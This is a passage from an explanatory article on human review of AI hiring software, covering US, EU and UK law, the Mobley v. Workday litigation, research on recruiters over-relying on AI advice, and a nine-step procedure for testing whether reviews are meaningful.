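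This is the clearest American definition of a real review, and it closely resembles the European one. An override rate provides some evidence about the third condition, because a recruiter who has changed decisions was evidently able to, but almost none about the second.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences a decision, and it provides for meaningful human review afterwards, as far as is commercially reasonable. That duty applies when a rejected applicant asks for a second look, so an employer couldn't meet it by showing how often recruiters overrode the software in the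 original screening. Colorado has changed its plans repeatedly, so employers should check the current text before relying on any summary.

According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since October 2026 from defending themselves against a rejected applicant's discrimination claim by blaming AI software.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on hiring software depends on who made the decision. In 2023, Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has disabilities, sued the software vendor Workday rather than the employers. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening features and been hired for none. His main argument is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

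A Workday spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that the company's tools don't make hiring decisions. Workday also denies that its software considers race, age or disability, and says it tests its products rigorously.

The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, July 2024) let part of the case against Workday go ahead. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, but accepted that it could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had handed its software their traditional job of rejecting applicants.

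She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, whose maker isn't responsible if an employer uses it to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview anyone above a certain age. By the same reasoning, a knockout question about a lorry licence is the employer's own rule, even if Workday's system enforces it. But when Workday's model grades a CV, it does more than enforce the employer's rule.

The speed of the rejections helped Mobley at this stage, when the judge had to take his allegations as true. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which publishes case histories, quotes the judge's conclusion that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the alleged bias in the training data, supported a plausible inference of automatic rejection. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law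 Journal*, points out that the cause of the 1:50 a.m. rejection still had to be tested in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence.

### The 2025 ruling on recommendations

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*), which people can join by opting in under federal age discrimination law. The collective is open to people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations".

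Under the order, that phrase means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that the result either went to the employer or led to an automatic rejection. A "low" grade could qualify, and the judge left the two sides to work out whether a "good" or "fair" grade would too. An employer has the same problem when it tries to count overrides without having defined which labels mean "advance".

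Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, because its AI can't reject an applicant unless the employer participates in some way. The judge replied that Mobley claims the software participates in the decision, which is broader than claiming it rejects people automatically. Workday also pointed out that customers can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. She answered that the collective already leaves out people whose applications the AI never assessed. She added that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question common to the whole group, however much weight each employer gives the results.

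This reasoning limits how far a human reviewer can protect a vendor from liability. The alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer even if a recruiter reads his CV afterwards. He doesn't need to show at this stage that he would have got the job. But the standard for preliminary certification is low, roughly whether the claim is plausible, and the only direct effect of certification is that people get a notice inviting them to join the case. Workday could ask the judge to reconsider certification once there was more evidence.

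### The case since June 2026

On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's discrimination law to proceed. The law firm Duane Morris explains the decision in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The judge rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on that of its customers, because under California law an agent can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. She also found that the plaintiffs had adequately tied the alleged conduct to California, where Workday is based.

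The judge let one plaintiff argue that the software screens people out using signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a new theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs hadn't had permission to add them. She didn't decide whether any of the allegations were true.

In September, the plaintiffs asked for class certification. Unlike a collective, a class can include people who never signed up. The judge has not yet ruled on the motion, although the ITPro article suggests that the class action has already been approved. According to Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs claim disparities of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, and argue that rejections in the evening, overnight and at weekends suggest automation.

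Standard deviations measure how unlikely it is that a gap arose by chance, not how large it is. For example, if two groups each submitted a million applications, advancing 10% of one group's and about 9.25% of the other's would produce a gap of 18 standard deviations. The judge would also need to know how big the disparity was and whether the software caused it.

Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the class and one asking the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse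 age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a fair reply to the claim that a long run of rejections proves AI was at work, but it is weaker evidence that the AI made no difference. Most applications fail anyway, so a plaintiff could have had a 2% chance of an interview at one group of employers and a 4% chance at the other and still have reported much the same experience with both.

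The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the collective, the people who joined it could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). By late November 2026, no court had found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### How review records could help either side

The time on a rejection email sent at 1:50 a.m. doesn't show how the decision was made. The AI may have triggered the rejection, or Mobley may have given an answer that the employer treated as disqualifying. A recruiter in another time zone may have read his application. If the rejection came days after he applied, a recruiter may also have decided in the afternoon and the system may have sent the email overnight.

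A review record could help show whether a recruiter or the AI grade decided an application's outcome, if it includes when someone opened the application, what grade was on the screen, who or what made the decision, and when the email to the applicant went out. If recruiters at many employers opened poorly graded applications and advanced a good number of them, that would support Workday's claim that its customers make the decisions. If they rejected whole batches without opening them, the plaintiffs could argue that the grade had decided the outcome.

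The override rate would prove less than either side might hope. Suppose software gives a "low" grade to 60 of 100 older drivers and 40 of 100 younger ones, all equally qualified. The recruiter advances every driver who wasn't graded low, plus one in ten of the low-graded drivers from each group.

| | Older drivers | Younger drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Graded "low" | 60 | 40 |
| Promoted by the recruiter | 6 | 4 |
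| Advanced in total | 46 | 64 |

The recruiter overrode ten low grades and treated older and younger drivers alike, yet the younger drivers were still much more likely to advance. Both sides could cite true facts, Workday the overrides and the plaintiffs the gap. To determine the software's effect, a court would need to know how similar applicants fared with different grades or no grade.

Getting the records is also a problem, because the recruiters work for employers who aren't being sued. Workday hosts the applicants' data, but its contracts normally forbid it to look at confidential personal data. According to the 2025 order, the contracts make an exception for court orders.

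Employers have reason to keep such records even if nobody proves that they used AI. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether the employer used AI. The employer may still have to explain how it screened applicants, which will be easier if someone recorded the process at the time.

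### Two hundred approvals in an hour

Suppose the haulage company's software recommends advancing 40 drivers and rejecting 160. The recruiter approves all 200 recommendations in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. If she spends a minute on each driver she advances, that leaves 20 minutes for the 160 rejections, or 7.5 seconds each.

She may have read something in 18 seconds. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment took about 20 seconds per application without any AI, although they were judging only mathematical ability. Still, the company would struggle to show that she considered all the relevant information about the 160. Assuming it can't, and that each law applies, the likely results are as follows.

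| Law | How it would treat her hour | What the company would owe |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The rejections are probably solely automated | A permitted ground for automated decisions, and human intervention on request |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The software is high-risk whatever she does, and her pace casts doubt on the oversight | Competent and supported staff, monitoring, logs, notice to candidates |
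| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Probably no meaningful involvement in the rejections | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Covered if she relied only or mainly on the label | Yearly bias audit, published summary, advance notice |
| California employment regulations | Covered whatever she does | Four years of records, and liability if the result is discriminatory |
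| California privacy regulations, from January 2027 | Fails the test if she didn't analyse the applications | Mainly notice before use, information on request, and an opt-out or an exception to it |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Covered if the labels materially influenced the outcome | Notices, and human review after a rejection where commercially reasonable |

Suppose she had overridden ten of the recommendations because the depot manager had time for only 30 interviews. Her override rate would be 5% instead of zero, but every row of the table would stay the same. She would have turned down ten recommended drivers without looking any more closely at the 160 the software had not recommended.

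A colleague might spend two days on the same 200 applications and also agree with every recommendation. If she read each application, could change any result, and left notes showing how she judged the drivers, the company would have a good case that she was meaningfully involved under the British test, even though she overrode nothing. The AI Act and California's employment regulations would still apply to the company. If the software had marked down older drivers for a reason that looked sensible in each file, her careful review would not protect the company from a discrimination claim.

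## Setting up a review that can be checked

The colleague who spent two days on 200 applications could defend her work because she left notes. Most recruiters have no reason to leave any, since the applicant tracking system requires only a click. An employer that wants evidence of a real review therefore has to plan for it before the vacancy opens. Experiments support some of the nine steps below, and the rest rely on reasoning because nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on working recruiters.

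### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee a risky system effectively only under four conditions. For the haulage company's recruiter, these conditions would mean the following.

- *Power to intervene.* She can advance a driver the software graded low, and her decision stands. If the depot manager only ever interviews drivers with a "strong" label, the recruiter's override button is what the paper calls a pseudo-option.
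- *Access to the relevant facts.* She has the whole application, the depot manager's own requirements, and a list of mistakes the software is known to make.
- *Self-control.* She can keep her attention on the task and act on her own judgement. On her 150th CV of the day, she may have every fact on the screen and take none of it in.
- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to catch mistakes, and her other duties don't pull against that. The paper's example is an HR manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker, she can't do both.

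Sterz and colleagues add that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. By that standard, an employer that gives its recruiter no time or no real power can't fairly blame her for a bad rejection. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with its crash than people who had a meaningful choice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that such overseers can become scapegoats for the organisation's failures.

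### Carrying out the review

*1. Choosing which decisions need a person.* For the vacancy with 400 applicants and a cutoff at rank 40, reading the 40 recommended CVs takes two hours at three minutes each. Reading 40 more from below the cutoff brings the total to four hours, and reading all 400 would take 20. If the company has only four hours for this, software alone will reject the other 320 drivers, and the company should put that in writing. The ICO expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about each candidate or to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

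Every decision that needs human review needs one named person responsible for it. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their oversight template for a hypothetical hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other.

*2. Blind review of a sample.* The system picks ten of the 80 applications the recruiter will read at random and hides their grades until she has recorded "advance" or "reject" for each. This adds little work, because she has to read those CVs anyway. In the alien-medicine experiments, people who answered first followed poor advice less often. Sterz and colleagues report that thinking about a case first seems to partly counter anchoring, the pull of a figure one has already seen, though people like the system less.

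Blind review usually fails because the order of a sorted list reveals the grade. The recruiter may also rush her first answer because she knows she can change it, so the log should record how long she takes on each answer.

*3. The software should show the grounds for each recommendation.* The recruiter should see which requirements the software marked as met, the CV passage behind each one, and what it failed to find. She can then check "no lorry licence found" in seconds. If the vendor already supplies this information, displaying it takes almost no extra work.

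The company shouldn't expect explanations to make the recruiter catch more of the AI's errors. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports five experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees. Each participant judged 16 two-page CVs for a job as head of quality management. Half of the candidates were suitable, and a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong. Three of the experiments compared advice with and without an explanation, which was either a heatmap of the words that mattered most to the AI or a chart of how fully the candidate met each criterion. Explanations raised overall accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points and didn't reduce reliance on wrong advice.

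The paper's participants made yes-or-no decisions, so those given wrong advice could be correct only by overriding it. On average, they overrode 56% to 63% of the wrong advice, depending on the experiment, while people without advice judged 68% to 73% of candidates correctly. Participants who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as correct advice, so asking them which recommendations looked doubtful would not have exposed the errors.

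Other findings are mixed. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that written explanations supporting the AI's answer caused over-reliance, because people tend to believe plausible text without checking it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found no significant effect from written explanations, but a significant improvement when people could see the AI's confidence level. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites a study in which highlighting only the explanations that matched a person's own reasoning reduced over-reliance.

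*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI. For hiring, the first kind seems safer. A list of facts to check at least sends the recruiter back to the CV, but she may read a fluent paragraph about the candidate instead of the CV.

*4. Agreeing and overriding should take equal effort.* Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after an override may avoid overriding when they doubt they can explain it well. They cite no hiring experiment that tests this hypothesis.

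At 20 seconds each, writing reasons for all 80 decisions would take 27 minutes. The system could instead require a reason for a random quarter of decisions, regardless of their outcome, which would take about seven minutes. Recruiters will soon paste in "good match" unless the form requires a specific fact from the application.

*5. Logging time, order and reasons.* For each application, the log should record when the recruiter opened and closed it, where it stood on the list, what grade she saw, what she decided, and any reason she gave. In *Human review*, a guidance page for technical and compliance staff, the ICO asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. The company should log agreements too, or it will have no record of most of her work. It could use the order of the decisions to check whether she agrees more often as she tires.

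Logging costs little if the applicant tracking system already collects these details, but may need paid development if the system stores only the final status. The times are also easy to misread. A recruiter can leave an application open over lunch, or download 40 CVs and read them outside the system, where the reading time isn't recorded.

### Testing the review

*6. Open a random sample below the cutoff.* The ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates, so an employer can't assume that anyone will notice a good driver among them. The system should draw 40 of the 360 drivers below the cutoff at random and mix them with the recommended drivers. Reviewing these 40 takes the second two hours in the time budget.

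Suppose the recruiter would advance 4 of the 40. That suggests she would advance about 36 of all 360 (10%), but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 23%, or 14 to 83 drivers. If four similar vacancies together give 16 out of 160, the interval narrows to about 6% to 16%. These intervals are valid only if the drivers are picked at random. The depot manager also has to keep some interview places free for any good drivers the recruiter finds.

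*7. The review should include seeded cases.* *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting deliberate mistakes into AI advice to see whether the user rejects them. It compares this to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. The ICO's guidance page lists "mystery shopping" with misleading information as an option. Neither source reports a trial with recruiters.

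A real driver could lose out on a job if the company changed his grade, so the company should invent drivers instead. The depot manager and a colleague first agree on the right answer for each invented driver. One might have ten years' experience and a low grade, and another a strong grade and no licence. Others need correct grades so that the company can measure false overrides. Someone should add the invented drivers after the software has ranked the real ones, so that they don't push a real one below the cutoff, and remove them before the depot manager books interviews.

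If recruiters catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. A single recruiter who catches 6 of 8 also scores 75%, but her interval is about 41% to 93%, far too wide to judge her individually. Reading 60 wrong and 60 correct cases takes six hours, spread over several vacancies, and somebody has to write the cases without making them too easy. Hunter and colleagues suggest varying the mistakes from minor to obvious when it's unclear how serious an error has to be.

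*8. Results by group.* According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers that automate hiring decisions to test regularly and review for bias every month. For each group, the company should compare how many people the software recommended with how many the recruiter advanced, promoted, and demoted. Totals for the final shortlist can't show whether a gap between groups came from the software or the recruiter.

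An American rule of thumb treats it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Kaya and Bogers use the rule only for illustration, and it needs caution when numbers are small. Suppose 20 women and 380 men apply, and the recruiter advances 1 woman and 38 men. The women's selection rate is half the men's, but advancing one more woman would have made the rates equal. The company should pool several months of data and compare drivers who meet the same requirements. It also needs data on sex, ethnicity and age, which applicants should be free to withhold and recruiters shouldn't see.

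The company could also use seeded cases, giving different recruiters the same CV and grade but changing the candidate's name, much as researchers do in experiments on biased advice.

*9. Acting on the results.* Before the review starts, the company should decide which results will trigger a change and who will make it. For example, it might stop showing grades if the detection rate falls below 60%. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that almost any arrangement could pass as the best possible one in hindsight. In its guidance, the ICO asks for documented error tolerances and reports to senior management, and suggests a fallback such as manual review.

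Hunter and colleagues would first warn someone who misses errors, and train them only if the problem continues. If many people miss the same error, the employer should change the system. It should also look for real applicants harmed by that error. If recruiters overlooked seeded applications from drivers whose licences had French names, somebody should search the unopened applications for real applicants like them. This search can delay hiring, so it often doesn't happen, especially if the results arrive after the jobs have been filled.

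The tests need repeating, but Langer and colleagues say it is unclear how often. It seems sensible to repeat them after a software update or when a new recruiter starts.

### Who sets the pace

Suppose the recruiter has 20 such vacancies in a month. At four hours each, reading takes 80 hours, about half her working time. If she has only 40 hours to spare, the company can hire help, wait longer for shortlists, or stop sampling below the cutoff. If nobody chooses, she will have to find the time herself, probably by reading faster.

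Whoever sets the speed target should therefore also receive the review's results and answer for them. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. The manager in their hiring example faces this conflict, because he or she must check the AI's score for each candidate and is also responsible for "successful and quick task completion". The employer could set a target in days for the whole process and leave applications per hour out of the recruiter's appraisal.

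Many employers could reward agreement with the software by accident, though few do so openly. If a supervisor questions every override and never an agreement, recruiters will learn that agreeing is safer. A dashboard that presents agreement with the AI as a quality score has the same effect. The ICO has written that staff need the authority, incentives and support to override an AI system. A bonus for overrides would have the same faults as a minimum override rate.

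Finally, the recruiter needs a way to get more time for the review without asking the person whose target the delay would set back. A simple rule would tie the deadline to the number of applications. If 600 people apply and the software recommends 60, reading those and 60 from below the cutoff takes six hours instead of four, and the deadline moves accordingly. In its guidance, the ICO similarly asks for manageable caseloads and independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions. No trial has tested these rules on recruiters, but the experiments with timers give some reason to adopt them.

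### A one-page report

The results should fit on one page, with the override rate next to the figures needed to interpret it. This invented example covers ten vacancies with 400 applicants each.

| Measure | Result | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 9% | 72 of 800 reviewed applications |
| Demotions | 8% | 32 of 400 recommended drivers |
| Promotions | 10% | 40 of 400 drivers sampled below the cutoff |
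| Detection rate | 75% (63–84%) | 45 of 60 seeded errors |
| False override rate | 5% (2–14%) | 3 of 60 correct seeded recommendations |
| Agreement before seeing the grade | 82% | 100 blind reviews |
| Agreement after seeing the grade | 91% | The same 100 reviews |
| Median review time, advanced | 3 min 10 s | Log |
| Median review time, rejected | 1 min 20 s | Log |
| Never opened | 80% | 3,200 of 4,000 applications |

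Recruiters missed a quarter of the seeded errors and spent less than half as long on drivers they rejected, even though the 9% looks unremarkable. If they would have advanced 10% of the unopened applications too, about 320 drivers missed out. So the company would probably gain more from opening extra applications below the cutoff than from retraining its recruiters.

The page needs the false override rate as well as the detection rate, to reveal what Raees and Papangelis call under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Frequent overrides can reduce accuracy even when they look like independent judgment. In one of the five CV experiments, HR employees overrode about 35% of the advice, by the paper's averages. They made the right decision 67% to 68% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

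The report should also name the software version and the person who signed it off. A second table should give the comparison by group.

### Objections

The procedure more than doubles the reading time. For one vacancy, reading only the recommended CVs takes two hours. Under the procedure, 80 CVs take four hours, a dozen seeded cases take 36 minutes, and the written reasons take seven minutes. A large employer can reuse seeded cases, but one that fills a single job a year will never collect 60 errors, though it can still sample below the cutoff and record blind reviews. Hunter and colleagues expect outside specialists to run drills for smaller firms. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing people only where the checklist leaves doubt. That would save money, but a checklist that confirms a recruiter's training doesn't show whether she catches errors.

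Recruiters may also recognise the tests. An invented driver has no LinkedIn profile and no former employer to ring, and a recruiter who suspects a test will read more carefully than usual, which makes the measured detection rate too high. The company can ask recruiters to flag suspected tests and see how often they are right, or compare reading times for seeded and real applications. Hunter and colleagues also warn that people may start rejecting good advice after a drill. A rising false override rate would be a sign of this.

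Surveillance is harder to deal with, because a log of every minute can make recruiters anxious, and a manager who sees that one of them takes four minutes per CV may turn the log into a new speed target. The company should tell recruiters that it runs tests, explain the results afterwards, report figures for the team, and keep individual reading times from whoever appraises them. Hunter and colleagues recommend watching for harm to staff morale. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, and a recruiter who feels spied on may stop caring whether the review works.

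Some employers would be more honest if they automated the decision and audited the software. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, and a recruiter who approves 360 rejections without reading the applications does little to check them. If employers were open about automating rejections, drivers would at least know what had happened and, where the law allows it, have a way to object. But an audit needs people to carefully judge applications from both sides of the cutoff without seeing the grades, so the employer would avoid routine reviews but still have to do much of the testing.

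A mixture makes most sense for the haulage company. The recruiter properly reviews 80 applications, and the company tells the other 320 drivers that software rejected them and that they can ask for a person to review their application. If one in ten asks, the recruiter has 32 more applications to read, which takes about an hour and a half.
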